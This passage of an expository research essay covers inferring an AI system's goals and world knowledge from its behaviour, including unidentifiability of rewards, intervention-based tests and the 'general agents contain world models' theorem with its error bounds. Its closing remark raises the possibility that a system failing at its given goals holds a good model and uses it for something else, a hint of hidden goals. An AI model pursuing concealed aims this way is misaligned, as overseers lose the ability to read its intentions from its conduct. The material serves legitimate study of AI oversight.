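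New environments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown planner can make different mistakes in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation can't supply. Abels and colleagues make one such assumption when they require their models to favour better actions over worse ones, if they favour either. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation.

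*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Interventions can distinguish the two worlds, as can the agent's statements about its preferences if they are reliable. For the tutoring app, an intervention can show that its decisions respond to time. We need an assumption about the app's competence to tell whether it is trying to increase time or trying to reduce it and always getting the direction wrong, though developers may not need to know which in order to fix it.

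### What competence reveals about knowledge

A researcher who knows a system's goal can infer what the system knows from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that a researcher can recover this model from the agent's choices.

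The method uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and an agent will press it 100 times. Before pressing it, the agent must commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so it should choose "more" when $k$ is 10 and "at most" when $k$ is 50. Dividing the value of $k$ at which it switches, about 30, by the 100 presses gives roughly the probability its choices imply.

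Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.22 of the truth when $n$ is 11 and within 0.07 when $n$ is 101. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

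The theorem's conditions exclude many real systems. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its rules can't change. The agent must see the whole state and always act the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

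Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the environment's probabilities can be recovered from such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice. The error bound is also weak for rare events. If $P$ is one in a thousand, the bound with $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be competent at long tasks and still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

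The theorem also doesn't cover a system trained for a single goal, such as the tutoring app, because researchers can't give it other goals and watch how its choices change. And although the theorem implies that a competent system has a good model of the world, it doesn't imply that a system that fails at the goals it is given lacks one. The failing system may have a good model and use it for something else.
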